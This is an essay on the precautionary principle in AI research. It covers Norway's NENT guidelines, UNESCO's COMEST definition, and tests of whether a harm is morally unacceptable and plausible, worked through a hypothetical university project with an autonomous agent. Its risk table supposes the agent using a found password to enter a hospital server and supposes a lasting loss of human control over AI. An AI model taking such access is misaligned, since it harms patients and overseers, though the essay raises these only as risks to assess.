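# The precautionary principle in AI research: how researchers should act on plausible but uncertain harms

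## What the precautionary principle asks of AI researchers

Under the precautionary principle, people should act before there is proof of harm if an activity may cause morally unacceptable harm and scientific analysis gives reason to take the possibility seriously. The principle developed in environmental law and public health, where it mostly guides governments. In Norway it is also a rule of research ethics. The National Committee for Research Ethics in Science and Technology (NENT), an independent advisory body, expects researchers to heed it and names AI research as a field where it matters.

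Guideline 10 of NENT's *Guidelines for Research Ethics in Science and Technology* (2024) applies when there is plausible but uncertain knowledge that an innovation, an application of technology or the development of a whole research field may have ethically unacceptable consequences for people, society or nature. Researchers in the field must then strive to contribute knowledge relevant to observing the precautionary principle, and must work with other parties where relevant. NENT also makes them partly responsible for enabling precautionary risk evaluations and for helping to avoid or reduce the harm.

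The duty therefore seems to apply to every researcher in the field, including those whose own projects are harmless. It requires effort, but nobody has to guarantee a result. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, a booklet that NENT initiated as background reading for its guidelines, Strand and Oughton (2009) asked scientists to be open about uncertain consequences and to encourage research into them. They rejected the idea that researchers must prevent all harm, which would be impossible.

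### Risk, uncertainty, ignorance and prevention

A risk is a possible harm, which people describe by how likely it is and how bad it would be. Few homes burn down in a given year, but the loss would be so large that most owners buy insurance. Strand and Oughton use this as their everyday example of precaution.

Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge of whether a harm will occur, how it will occur or how severe it will be, and it may or may not be quantified. In the 1960s and 1970s, mothers heard that babies should sleep on their stomachs, advice that scientists now associate with an increase in cot death. People already knew about cot death, but they didn't know it was connected with sleeping position.

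With ignorance the gap in knowledge is wider, because people do not know which harms are possible. Doctors who prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women in the late 1950s were not watching for malformed limbs, since hardly anyone had thought the drug might harm the unborn child. NENT's *Statement on research ethics in artificial intelligence* (2019) calls this condition "full uncertainty" and "unknown unknowns".

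Decision theorists distinguish more sharply between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a decision as one under risk only if the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both available. A decision is under uncertainty if the outcomes are clear but the probabilities are missing or imprecise, and under ignorance if even the list of outcomes is incomplete. NENT uses the terms more loosely, with "uncertainty" as a neutral term and "risk" for something undesirable, and holds that both matter for research ethics even when nobody can quantify them. A researcher therefore cannot set the principle aside merely because no one can put a probability on the harm.

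Precaution also differs from prevention, which is action against a harm whose cause and likelihood are already well known. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *The precautionary principle* gives 1910 as a time when employers could already have limited their workers' exposure to asbestos because of a plausible risk, had the idea of precaution existed. An employer who seals off asbestos today is practising prevention, because scientists have established its link with lung disease. According to the same encyclopedia, politicians and health authorities often confuse the two. Even specialists at the European Environment Agency have combined the terms, describing American practice as "precautionary prevention".

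### From German law to UNESCO

The principle emerged in German environmental law during the 1970s. The UN General Assembly recognized it in the 1982 World Charter for Nature, and states adopted it in 1992 as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. The European Union also included it in the Maastricht Treaty. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) observed that the principle still has no universally accepted definition, and that interpretations differ mainly over how much scientific uncertainty can prompt authorities to act.

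Two wordings of the precautionary principle matter most for what follows. Under the Rio wording, when threatened damage would be grave or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The other wording comes from a 2005 report by COMEST, UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology. When human activities may lead to "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain", it requires that "actions shall be taken to avoid or diminish that harm". NENT's *Guidelines for research ethics in science and technology* (2008) adopted this definition, and NENT has kept it since. COMEST also listed what makes a harm unacceptable, starting with threats to human life or health.

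Strand and Oughton call the Rio wording a "triple negative": a *lack* of certainty is *not* a reason for *postponing*. It rules out only uncertainty as an excuse, so a government that declines to act because a measure costs too much has not violated it. UNESCO's COMEST wording states a positive duty to act when a harm would be morally unacceptable and is plausible but uncertain. Strand and Oughton describe the weaker versions as passive, since they permit regulators to act, and the UNESCO version as active, since it commits them to act.

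The COMEST wording is much stronger than the Rio wording on whether to act, but much less definite on how far to go. Strand and Oughton say regulators can meet the commitment by setting up risk management procedures or by starting research, and COMEST itself asked for actions in proportion to the seriousness of the harm.

Neither wording requires a researcher to prove that a project is safe. Some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists made that demand in a separate statement, written at the Wingspread conference in 1998, which placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. Critics of the precautionary principle often have this version in mind, which differs from the one NENT adopted.

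The European Commission wrote its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) with decision-makers in mind. It extended the principle well beyond the environment, to any case where a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" about human, animal or plant health. The Commission asked scientists for an evaluation as complete as possible, with the degree of uncertainty stated at each stage, but called the choice of an acceptable level of risk a political responsibility. It also warned against confusing the principle with the caution that scientists apply when they assess data.

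NENT moved the principle "upstream", in Strand and Oughton's word, from the regulation of technology to the research that produces it. Much of guideline 10 fits the Commission's division of labour, in which researchers supply knowledge and others decide. That division fits less well when the research is itself the risky activity. A group that trains an AI system and releases it on a network often assesses the risk and decides whether to take it in the same meeting.

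### Three editions of NENT's guidelines

NENT adopted its first guidelines in 2007 and printed them the next year. The second edition, *Guidelines for Research Ethics in Science and Technology*, appeared in 2016, and the third in September 2024. Alongside the precautionary duty, each edition requires researchers to make clear how certain their results are and to point out risks relevant to the use of those results.

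| Edition | Provisions | Duty towards the principle | Shared responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Articles 10 and 11 | "must strive to provide information" relevant for using it | Facilitating deliberations about the principle |
| 2016 | Guidelines 8 and 9 | "must strive to observe" it | Ensuring that evaluations rest on the principle; helping to avoid or diminish harm |
| 2024 | Guidelines 9 and 10 | "must pay heed to" it | Facilitating risk evaluations based on the principle; helping to avoid or diminish harm |

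In 2007 the precautionary article was almost entirely about information. A stricter sentence in article 2 of the same edition, on sustainable development, required researchers to exercise caution when conducting research that might have grave consequences for the environment or for humans, even if the threat was not certain. NENT dropped that sentence in 2016 and added the shared responsibility for avoiding or reducing harm to the precautionary guideline. That guideline now covers harm from the field as a whole, but it no longer directly addresses how to run an experiment. In the 2024 edition, guideline 1 covers this by requiring researchers to minimise the risk of adverse effects on people, society and nature.

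The 2024 change from "strive to observe" to "pay heed to" seems to weaken the requirement. To observe a principle is to do what it directs, whereas someone can pay heed to a principle and conclude that it does not apply to the case at hand. But the heading also drops "strive", so the weaker verb comes with a firmer "must". The Norwegian text, NENT's *Forskningsetiske retningslinjer for naturvitenskap og teknologi* (2024), uses "forholde seg til", which roughly means "relate to" or "deal with". The English version translates the same phrase as "addressing" in a remark on AI in the introduction. This suggests a duty to engage with the principle and reach a reasoned view on it.

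The text under the heading has hardly softened. Researchers must still strive to contribute knowledge, and the COMEST definition still requires action. In some respects NENT widened the guideline. It added innovations to what can trigger the duty, replaced "health, society, or the environment" with people, society and nature, including animals, and made explicit that the principle covers natural as well as man-made risks.

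### Whom the guidelines address, and with what force

NENT wrote the 2024 edition for students, researchers and the research community, in which it includes universities, research institutes, health trusts and industry. The edition is therefore meant for company laboratories as much as for university departments. Funders and clients share responsibility for research ethics in the projects they pay for. A second audience of research administrators, politicians and the general public can use the text as a source of knowledge.

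The guidelines are advisory. NENT calls their norms ethically binding for the research community, but it noted in the 2016 edition that it cannot impose sanctions. A researcher who breaches a guideline can face legal consequences only if the same conduct also broke a law.

Norway's Research Ethics Act of 28 April 2017 underpins the guidelines. It gives researchers a statutory duty of care and gives institutions responsibilities of their own. According to the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees, the Act applies to researchers and research in Norway. *Etikk i forskning og utdanning* (2025), a University of Bergen paper for its science and technology faculty, states that the individual researcher and the institution are both responsible for ensuring that all research follows recognised research ethical norms. The Act leaves it to others to write down these norms, and NENT has written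 many of those for science and technology. This gives guideline 10 some indirect weight. Ignoring it is not an offence in itself, but a researcher who had never considered it would probably find it harder to show due care.

### The 2019 statement on AI

NENT applied the principle to AI in its statement of November 2019. It had asked Norwegian research groups for their views in the summer of 2018, received 13 responses, and held a workshop in February 2019. Several respondents felt that public debate portrayed AI as dystopian. Worries about general AI and fully autonomous systems seemed contrived to them, because most actual research was on specific AI, meaning systems for fairly narrow services such as recognising faces or playing chess. NENT partly agreed, writing that the public portrayal of AI can resemble a "moral panic". But it also noted that the possible long-term harm was considerable,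 and took this as a reason to look far ahead.

The precautionary principle requires "plausible but uncertain knowledge", so it does not apply under full uncertainty. There is great uncertainty about AI, and people disagree about whether some bad consequences will ever occur, especially with fully autonomous systems. But the development of specific AI has many known consequences, and the evidence for the risks is often substantial enough for the principle to apply. When it does, AI researchers must describe and communicate the risks of developing and using AI in their own field.

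NENT reported disagreement about fully autonomous systems but did not say that the principle excludes them. Disagreement is different from full uncertainty. People who argue over whether a particular harm will occur have at least identified it, so they are not wholly ignorant of it, and competent people can be expected to differ over a harm that is plausible but uncertain. The dispute alone cannot settle whether the harms from autonomous systems are plausible enough for the principle to apply. That depends on the evidence, and there is far more of it now than there was in 2019.

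The paragraph also contrasts "fully autonomous systems" with "specific AI", although NENT itself places them on separate scales. One scale runs from systems that an operator controls remotely to fully autonomous ones, which make all decisions themselves based on a task from an operator. The other runs from specific to general AI. A program that trades a single commodity without consulting anyone would be both specific and fully autonomous, and the statement does not make clear how to treat it.

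The phrase "many known consequences" raises a more practical difficulty because it blurs prevention, which applies to known harms, with precaution, which applies to uncertain ones. A researcher who can foresee that a system will treat some group of people worse than others does not need the precautionary principle to see that something must be done. On a charitable reading, the *type* of harm is known from other systems but its occurrence in the new one is uncertain, so precaution does fit. The distinction still matters, because treating an established harm as a matter of precaution reopens a settled debate about whether the harm is plausible.

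NENT also asks rather less of AI researchers here than the guideline it has just quoted requires. Researchers must describe and communicate risk, but the statement does not explain what diminishing the harm would mean for AI. It calls for systematic studies of the risks of AI development, and for researchers and policy makers to recognise unknown unknowns. Researchers can act on these calls even under full uncertainty, where the principle itself gives no guidance.

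The 2019 statement is old by the standards of the field, and NENT has done much work on AI since. According to its annual report for 2024, *Årsmelding 2024*, AI was the committee's main concern apart from the revision of the guidelines. AI was again the central theme of *Årsmelding 2025*. That year the committee held two webinars on AI and research ethics, commented on the draft of a Norwegian AI act, and began an anthology on AI and research ethics that it planned to finish in 2026. It listed no new statement on AI for 2025, and the 2024 guidelines still refer readers to the 2019 statement. The wider group of Norwegian committees seems content with general rules. In *Årsrapport fra De nasjonale forskningsetiske komiteene 2025*, the annual report of their joint body, FEK, the committees agree that the existing guidelines can also be applied to AI.

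### How unusual the duty is

Few other codes of research ethics include this. Strand and Oughton wrote in 2009 that the scope of NENT's guidelines was "broad and perhaps somewhat unusual", and gave the articles on uncertainty and precaution as their example. They added that few national or international guidelines connected ethics with scientific uncertainty, and that practising scientists might well wonder whether they, the authorities or the users of a technology were responsible.

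Whether a code includes a precautionary duty depends partly on how it defines research ethics. NENT notes that research integrity is commonly separated from research ethics internationally, and cites as an example the European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity from All European Academies, a federation of academies. Integrity in this narrow sense means good scientific practice, such as honest reporting, fair authorship, and avoiding fabrication and plagiarism. A researcher can meet all of these standards and still build something dangerous. NENT's definition of research ethics includes both integrity and responsibility for how society uses the knowledge, and a precautionary duty fits naturally within that responsibility.

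Some codes for particular technologies are closer to NENT's guideline. The European Commission's 2008 code of conduct for nanoscience research and the code for robotics engineers that the European Parliament annexed to its 2017 resolution on robotics both include a clause on precaution. NENT's guideline differs in that it covers all of science and technology and calls for knowledge as well as care.

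Recent guidance on AI does not necessarily take the same approach. In June 2026, the Finnish National Board on Research Integrity (TENK) published a recommendation on AI in research to help researchers identify, assess and manage ethical risks. According to the University of Oulu's *TENK Recommendation "Artificial Intelligence in Research"* (2026), the recommendation's key message is that the ethical principles of research do not change as technology develops. This message is compatible with a precautionary duty but does not create one.

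### An example project

Suppose that, as an ordinary research project, a university group plans to train and test an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking actions on a computer. The group wants the agent to be able to work on open-ended computer tasks for several days. An operator gives it a task at the start, such as reproducing the results of a published paper. The agent then chooses its own steps, writes and runs code, looks things up and corrects its mistakes, and no one checks on it until it reports back.

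This system is fully autonomous, or very nearly so, by NENT's definition, and it is not specific AI because it can do many kinds of task. NENT recorded disagreement about such systems in 2019. Some of its possible harms are ordinary, such as deleting files it should have kept or running up a large computing bill, and the group should prevent these as any competent engineers would. It is less clear whether the agent might get into systems that nobody meant it to enter, or whether other people might use the published training method to build something worse. Guideline 10 applies to these harms if they are plausible and would be unacceptable.

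If the university is in Norway, the Research Ethics Act covers the group and its employer. Elsewhere the guideline has no official standing, though a group could choose to follow it. In either case, the researchers who write the plan and the colleague who reviews it before the first run have to make the judgements.

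## Judging whether a harm would be morally unacceptable

The group can begin by supposing that a harm has happened and asking whether it would be morally unacceptable, leaving the question of how likely it is for the next step. A researcher who thinks "this would be terrible, but it won't happen" has already judged the harm unacceptable.

COMEST gave four criteria in its 2005 report (Spanish edition: UNESCO, *Informe del Grupo de Expertos sobre el principio precautorio*, 2005). Under these criteria, harm to people or the environment is morally unacceptable if any one of the following is true: it threatens human life or health, it is serious and practically impossible to undo, it is unfair to present or future generations, or someone imposes it without properly considering the human rights of those affected.

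### The criteria applied to AI

Consider an accident caused by an AI agent, a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, and mass surveillance.

The accident meets the criterion on life and health if the agent shuts down a server that a hospital depends on, but not if it deletes a colleague's draft. Taken literally, this criterion has no lower limit, so even a mild headache would count. COMEST probably did not mean that, since UNESCO's experts wrote of "sufficiently serious" harm when they summed up the conditions for using the principle. A group can reasonably set trivial injuries aside if it says so.

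Irreversible harm must also be serious. Hattingh's *Ethical implications of scientific uncertainty in the context of climate change* quotes the English wording, "serious and effectively irreversible". A deleted draft with no backup can't be recovered, but few people would call that serious. "Effectively" means that no one could undo the harm in practice. COMEST gave the example of transplanting pig organs into people. A pig virus might infect a patient and spread to others, and by then it could be too late to stop it.

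Loss of control is the clearest case of irreversible harm from AI, because people who can no longer correct or switch off a system have lost their usual means of repairing a mistake. Losing control of a benign system also seems serious enough to be morally unacceptable, even if the system has harmed nobody, because everyone would depend on it staying benign and have no remedy if it did not.

In discussing fairness between generations, UNESCO's expert commission, COMEST, criticised cost-benefit analysts for valuing a dollar in fifty years below a dollar today because they expect people to be richer by then. This favours activities that bring benefits soon and harm later. COMEST held that a significant long-term harm is reason enough to act now, even if it threatens nobody's present interests. A lasting loss of control over AI would be such a harm, since later generations would inherit a situation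 they had no part in creating.

Fairness also matters among people alive today. COMEST objected to people creating a risk and leaving their neighbours or other countries to bear the consequences, though it did not demand that benefits and risks be spread equally. Mass surveillance can easily be unfair in this way, if the authorities watch a minority closely and the majority enjoys whatever security results. An accident caused by an AI agent can also be unfair, if it damages a stranger's server while the laboratory gets a publication from the research.

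The human rights criterion concerns how people impose a harm as well as how bad it is. Mass surveillance may be unacceptable on this ground even if it injures nobody and is easy to stop. In its 2019 statement, NENT cited China's use of AI to control and sanction its population as a threat to human dignity. It also doubted that an administration respects people's dignity when it treats them as collections of data. COMEST's wording requires "adequate consideration" of rights, so people can disagree about whether, for example, a limited, court-authorised search meets that requirement.

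### Why science cannot settle the question

Scientists can estimate how many people a surveillance system would misidentify, but they cannot determine by measurement how many would be too many. *The precautionary principle and its normative challenges* (von Schomberg, 2006) makes the general point that nobody can validly conclude that a product is acceptable without a standard of acceptability, which is a value judgement.

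Von Schomberg's main example is genetically modified crops. European law required governments to avoid "adverse effects" but did not define them, so the scientific advisers had to supply a standard. In 1994 the Dutch advisory committee assessed a herbicide-resistant oilseed rape and in effect judged an impact acceptable if nature could counterbalance it. Other possible standards were whether a crop did more harm than conventional farming and whether it would fit into sustainable farming. According to von Schomberg, European advisory bodies reached conflicting conclusions mostly because they chose different standards or applied them differently, and they hardly disagreed about the probability of major damage.

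Researchers who assess an AI agent also have to choose a standard. They might compare the agent with a human assistant who has the same access, compare it with ordinary software, or ask whether people could still oversee it. An agent that makes fewer mistakes than a human assistant could meet the first standard and still fail the third, even if everyone agrees on the facts. Von Schomberg would replace words like "serious" with a level of protection that political institutions have chosen. Where no such level exists for an activity, researchers should at least write down the standard they used.

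NENT reached a similar conclusion about AI. It wrote that the consequences people stress as unacceptable depend on their ethical perspective, values and interests. Even if two people agree on how an AI surveillance system works, one who is concerned with defence and security may see it as a benefit because it prevents crime and warns of danger, while one who is concerned with privacy may see it as a threat to personal integrity.

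NENT did not say who is right, and COMEST's criteria resolve only part of the dispute. Under those criteria, the security agency cannot answer the privacy complaint simply by pointing to its own benefit, because the complaint is about what happens to other people. The benefit still counts when the parties decide how much precaution is due. The parties may also still disagree about whether the agency has adequately considered rights.

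None of this makes the judgement arbitrary. UNESCO's experts observed that people who disagree about ethical theory or religion often agree on whether a particular act is wrong. Circumstances can also explain some differences in judgement. The experts suggested that a country facing an AIDS epidemic might be justified in allowing an experimental drug with unknown and possibly fatal side effects, even though this would seem to go against precaution.

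Surveys of what people dislike also will not establish whether a harm is morally unacceptable. UNESCO's report lists features that tend to make a risk less acceptable to people, including involuntary exposure, little control over the consequences, unclear benefits and an unfair distribution, and researchers would find these useful to consider. But people also tend to find a harm less acceptable the closer it is in space and time, so a group that judged harms by these reactions would neglect the future generations whom COMEST wanted to protect.

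### Consent as the test

*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) discusses Petrenko and McArthur's 2011 proposal for a single idea behind the phrase "morally unacceptable". On this account, the decisive question is whether the harm might fall on people who have not freely and knowingly agreed to take the risk. A person may play Russian roulette with his own life if he thinks the gamble worthwhile, but not with someone else's, however small the chance that the gun will fire and however much anyone stands to gain.

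The account fits AI research fairly well. Researchers who release an agent onto a network have agreed to take part in the experiment, but the owner of a server that the agent enters by mistake has not. The account also explains why a low probability of harm does not remove the owner's complaint.

An account that makes it unacceptable to put people at risk without their consent seems to condemn a great deal of ordinary life. Motorists put thousands of people at risk every day, through crashes and pollution, without asking for their consent. One reply is that everyone who takes part in traffic consents implicitly. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar answer that this leaves out people who are radically opposed to polluting vehicles, as well as the future generations who will inherit the damage. Petrenko and McArthur limit their principle to harms large enough to deprive people of what they are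 morally entitled to. This excludes trivial risks but not traffic, which kills people. Road deaths are a known harm, and so a matter for prevention rather than precaution, but the example still counts against the account because it concerns which harms are unacceptable, not how certain they are.

Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar accept the strict moral rule and even extend it, arguing that it would be wrong to play Russian roulette on an unwilling person with a water pistol. However, they treat the precautionary principle as a political principle rather than a moral one. Under it, a community takes precautions to make the duty not to impose risks without consent compatible with its other goals, values and needs. On this view, allowing traffic can be legitimate policy even though the risk remains morally unacceptable.

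This defends the principle against the traffic example, but if almost any activity that affects outsiders carries a morally unacceptable risk, the label no longer helps a researcher pick out the risks that need attention. The decision then depends entirely on the balancing, which is a task for a political community, preferably after public debate. A research group that did it alone would be weighing other people's safety against its own ambitions. It seems better to treat missing consent as a strong reason for concern, to consider along with the size of the harm, than as the whole test.

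COMEST takes a similar position. According to UNESCO's report, decisions that affect other people need their consent. When consent is impractical to obtain, or the people affected disagree, those who decide must make every effort to consult them and take their views into account.

### Who should judge

COMEST wanted the choice of precaution to be "the result of a participatory process", in the English wording that Hattingh quotes. According to UNESCO's report, an expert may be an authority on the facts but not on how to weigh the values involved. The report recommends involving other people when the experts define the problem, not only when they compare solutions. People who live with a risk may know about local conditions or effects that the assessors have missed.

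NENT likewise holds that those most affected by a decision must be guaranteed a say in it. It asks authorities and research institutions to involve citizens broadly in debating the purpose of research, how research initiatives are structured and how the results are used. It is sensible to give this duty to authorities and institutions, since a handful of researchers cannot organise a national debate.

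The consultation behind the 2019 statement suggests that judgments about harm depend on who is asked. NENT asked Norwegian research groups whether they saw anything worrying in the development of AI. The groups were optimistic overall, and NENT remarked that their answers reflected the concerns of researchers abroad to a lesser extent. This was a reasonable way to learn what Norwegian AI researchers thought, but it could not show what people affected by AI systems would find unacceptable.

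A university group can at least consult a few outsiders before it settles its list of harms. If the research involves an agent with network access, these outsiders might include the people who run the neighbouring systems and someone whose data those systems hold.

### Harm to the AI system itself

NENT's guideline covers harm to people, society and nature, and neither it nor COMEST's criteria mention harm to an AI system. Some philosophers extend precaution to AI that might be sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, cites the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who supports precautions once the chance of sentience would be "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland objects that nobody can say with confidence which side of such a threshold an AI system is on, because researchers disagree about what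 the signs of consciousness are and whether they apply to machines. He sees the same difficulty in the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's proposed moratorium on potentially conscious AI, because people cannot agree on which systems it should cover. McClelland would ask instead whether a system has states that *would* feel good or bad if it were conscious, since a system without such states cannot suffer whether or not it is conscious. It is also hard to establish whether a system has these states, but McClelland expects ordinary research to make progress on the question.

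### The judgement in the example project

For its agent, the group might draw up a table like this one.

| Possible harm | Who bears it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs up a large computing bill | The group and its funder | Acceptable if both agreed to the risk and can afford it |
| It deletes the only copy of another group's data | Colleagues who did not agree to the risk | Depends on the data: irreversible, but not always serious |
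| It enters a hospital's system and disrupts it | Patients and staff | Unacceptable: threatens life and health |
| Others use the published training method for mass surveillance | The people under surveillance | Unacceptable if they disregard those people's rights |
| People permanently lose control of more capable agents built with the method | Everyone, including future generations | Unacceptable: serious, irreversible and unfair to those who come later |

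The harms in the last two rows would come from other people's later work, but the group should still include them because guideline 10 applies to the whole field. Plausibility is a separate judgement, since a harm can be plainly unacceptable but too far-fetched to act on.

A poor judgement is often easiest to spot in the middle column. If the plan lists only a wasted computing budget, a delayed paper and embarrassment for the department, the group has considered only its own interests. The colleague who reviews the plan should also question any harm that the group calls acceptable because it is unlikely, since how likely a harm is and whether it is acceptable are separate judgements. The reviewer should also question a statement that the project is "beneficial on balance", because, as UNESCO's experts warned, a cost-benefit calculation can favour an activity that benefits a few people while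 the whole community bears the burden. The reviewer could ask the group to rewrite the row on the hospital as the hospital's staff would write it or, better, to show the row to them.

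## Judging whether a harm is plausible enough to count

The group has judged that disrupting a hospital would be unacceptable, and must now ask whether its agent could plausibly do so. Plausible harms lie between merely possible ones, which nobody can rule out, and established ones, which call for prevention.

A harm can be plausible without being probable. UNESCO's report borrows an example from the philosopher David Resnik, in which someone finds a lump in their skin and has too little evidence to say whether it is more likely to be cancerous or benign. They still have good reason to see a doctor, because cancer is a serious possibility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Resnik would count some threats as plausible even though people think them nearly impossible. This is harder to accept, because anyone who calls a threat nearly impossible has already judged its probability.

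### The tests on offer

COMEST requires a scientific analysis, and UNESCO's report describes the criteria a hypothesis of harm must meet. The hypothesis should rest on established knowledge and describe how the harm would come about. If the mechanism is unknown, evidence of a possible statistical correlation is enough. A hypothesis fails if it requires rejecting widely accepted facts and theories, or if it depends on radically new and unknown processes. The report also treats simple, direct hypotheses as more plausible than obscure, complicated ones.

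These conditions exclude fantasy and casual speculation, but they could also exclude a correct hypothesis that is not yet accepted. In 1854 the physician John Snow recommended removing the handles of London's water pumps to stop a cholera epidemic. UNESCO's report presents this as an early case of precaution, since the evidence that the pumps spread cholera was weak and the measure was cheap and very effective. Most doctors at the time believed that bad air spread the disease, so Snow's hypothesis passes the test only if the correlation between cases and pumps counts for more than the conflict with accepted theory.

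COMEST also requires the analysis to continue after the first decision, so that people can reconsider their measures. New evidence can make a harm more or less plausible. A group that judged a harm implausible two years ago therefore needs to reassess it, as does a group still taking precautions against a harm that later research has made doubtful.

The European Commission's test, "reasonable grounds for concern", is less specific about what makes a hypothesis acceptable. The evidence can be incomplete or inconclusive, but a preliminary scientific evaluation must have identified a potentially dangerous effect. The Commission was partly concerned with trade and wanted to stop governments from using the principle as disguised protectionism, since a government can always think of something that might be wrong with a foreign product it wants to keep out.

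*Prudent precaution* (2008), a report by the Health Council of the Netherlands to the Dutch environment minister, offers a third test. It generally counts an effect as plausible if at least some recognised experts in the relevant field are concerned about it. This test is easy to apply, but it depends on who counts as recognised and may miss a harm that falls between two fields. The report therefore also lists criteria that scientists routinely use to judge a hypothesis, such as whether it is coherent, how much it explains, and whether it has precedents or close analogies. Experts apply these criteria, and non-experts improve the result by asking critical questions.

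Kuhlau and colleagues proposed a test for life scientists whose legitimate work might threaten human health and security. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, they would require the scientific community to take precautions wherever "serious and credible concern" exists. Steve Clarke replied by asking why ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs a precautionary principle to supplement it, since its users can accept that such research poses plausible and serious risks. He has a point if analysts include harms they cannot quantify, but if they leave out every harm without a probability, a plausibility test brings those harms back into the discussion.

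In the example project, the claim that "the agent might harm a hospital" is too vague to assess under these tests. The group could instead write that the agent, while looking for data it needs, finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to log in to a hospital server on the same network. A security specialist can check each of those steps and say which have happened before and which would require something new.

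### How early a warning can count

Asbestos is a useful case for comparing these tests because the warnings came long before the proof. UNESCO's report gives the sequence. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was harmful. A 1906 report on a French factory described the deaths of 50 women who had worked with asbestos textiles, and in 1911 animal experiments gave further grounds for suspicion. British factory officials considered the evidence in 1911 and 1917, and both times found it insufficient to justify further action.

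The 1911 evidence on asbestos would probably have passed all the tests above. Exposed workers had died, experiments also suggested harm, and at least one competent official was worried. The British officials seem to have applied a stricter standard, closer to proof. The Netherlands also delayed, and banned asbestos only in 1993. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965, when the link with the cancer mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared some 34,000 of the 52,600 victims projected for 1969 to 2030.

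Supporters of precaution often cite asbestos because the early warnings turned out to be right. A fair test of any threshold would also include warnings that turned out to be wrong, and what people would have lost by acting on them. Asbestos does show that waiting for proof can do great harm when a disease takes decades to appear.

### The objection from mere possibility

The philosopher Neil Manson explained in 2002 why the precautionary principle fails if it drops the tests for plausibility and applies to any catastrophe that nobody can rule out. If the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, then the possibility that the precaution itself would cause a catastrophe is enough to forbid it, so the principle requires people both to act and to refrain.

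Suppose a critic tells the university group to cancel its project because the agent might somehow set off a nuclear war. A supporter could answer that the agent might somehow prevent one, so cancelling the project could be the fatal mistake. Neither has any evidence. Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite, has a similar problem, because one can also imagine a god who punishes people for believing.

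A plausibility threshold requires evidence that favours a particular harm over the alternatives that anyone could invent. Campaigners against the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine have argued that scientists cannot prove with absolute certainty that it never contributes to autism. That is true, but scientists cannot prove this about any food a child eats either. Large studies have found no link between the vaccine and autism, so the claim has less evidence for it than many claims that nobody makes.

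Any plausibility threshold high enough to exclude invented harms will also exclude some real ones for which evidence is not yet available. These exclusions are false negatives, findings of no harm where there is harm. A lower threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, which lead to more precautions that prove unnecessary.

The Health Council of the Netherlands found no single level of plausibility above which precaution is always appropriate. It wrote that people generally demand less plausibility when the threat is more severe. They are also readier to act if the activity brings little benefit or a safer alternative exists. The council pointed out that a policy of waiting for adequate evidence can also be criticized as subjective, like precaution, because somebody has to decide when the evidence is adequate.

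It is sensible to let the threshold fall as the harm gets worse, but there has to be a minimum that applies even to the end of the world. Without one, a sufficiently terrible harm would need no evidence at all, and Manson's objection would apply again. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner includes such a minimum in his version of the principle, which, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies only to outcomes that are in some adequate sense "realistic".

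A threshold also does not resolve cases where the precaution itself carries a plausible risk. The Health Council of the Netherlands gives the example of parents who worry that a mercury-based preservative in vaccines might damage children's nerves. If doctors stopped vaccinating for that reason, more children would catch infectious diseases. Both harms deserve attention, and people have to weigh them against each other.

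### Early research and ignorance

The tests work best when someone can describe the harm, which is often impossible early in research. This difficulty came up in the debate about nanotechnology. Myhr and Myskja (2011), in *Precaution or Integrated Responsibility Approach to Nanovaccines in Fish Farming*, considered using nanoparticles to deliver vaccines to farmed fish, which promised better protection against disease but raised concerns about the environment and health. A laboratory just starting such work may not have chosen the particle or the dose. At that point, "it may harm the environment" is too vague to act on, and a detailed account of particles building up in mussels near the fish pens would be mostly guesswork. According to the early-research objection, the principle gives no guidance at this stage. By the time someone can describe a specific harm, the researchers may have spent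 years and a lot of money on the design that causes it.

A harm can be plausible without a complete scenario, so this objection is strong only against people who expect one at the start. Even when nanotechnology was new, scientists could reason that some inhaled particles might behave like asbestos fibres. That comparison gave them a precedent, a route into the body and something to test. Another early worry was "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-replicating machines would consume everything on Earth. Scientists had far less reason to fear this, because nobody knew how to build such machines, and it gave them nothing to test.

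A more troubling worry is that a plausibility test misses the surprises that matter most. Industry introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as safe refrigerants, and chemists first proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. UNESCO's report notes that governments later banned CFCs because that hypothesis was plausible. In 1930 no one had proposed it, so anyone applying COMEST's test or the Commission's then would have found no grounds for concern about ozone.

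Official bodies have disagreed on whether the principle should cover such cases. The European Environment Agency proposed a definition, quoted by the Health Council of the Netherlands, that explicitly includes situations of "ignorance" as well as complexity and uncertainty. The Health Council instead made plausibility a precondition. It argued that if a threat is not a genuine and serious possibility, there may be no significant uncertainty to deal with.

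In its 2019 statement on AI, NENT excludes full uncertainty but still asks researchers to recognise unknown unknowns. These positions are compatible if recognising unknown unknowns means looking for them and being ready to respond, since nobody can take measures against a harm they have not thought of.

UNESCO's experts consider ignorance culpable only when people fail to seek and use the knowledge available to them, including general knowledge of the kind of situation they are in. A driver may not know that an old car's brakes are about to fail, but knows that old cars have such faults and is therefore responsible for having the brakes checked. The experts add that people who cannot assess the risks to a complex system may still know enough to make it more resilient. The same reasoning could have applied to CFCs. Nobody in 1930 foresaw damage to the ozone layer, but chemists knew that CFCs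 were very stable, and mistakes with a substance that lasts for decades are hard to correct.

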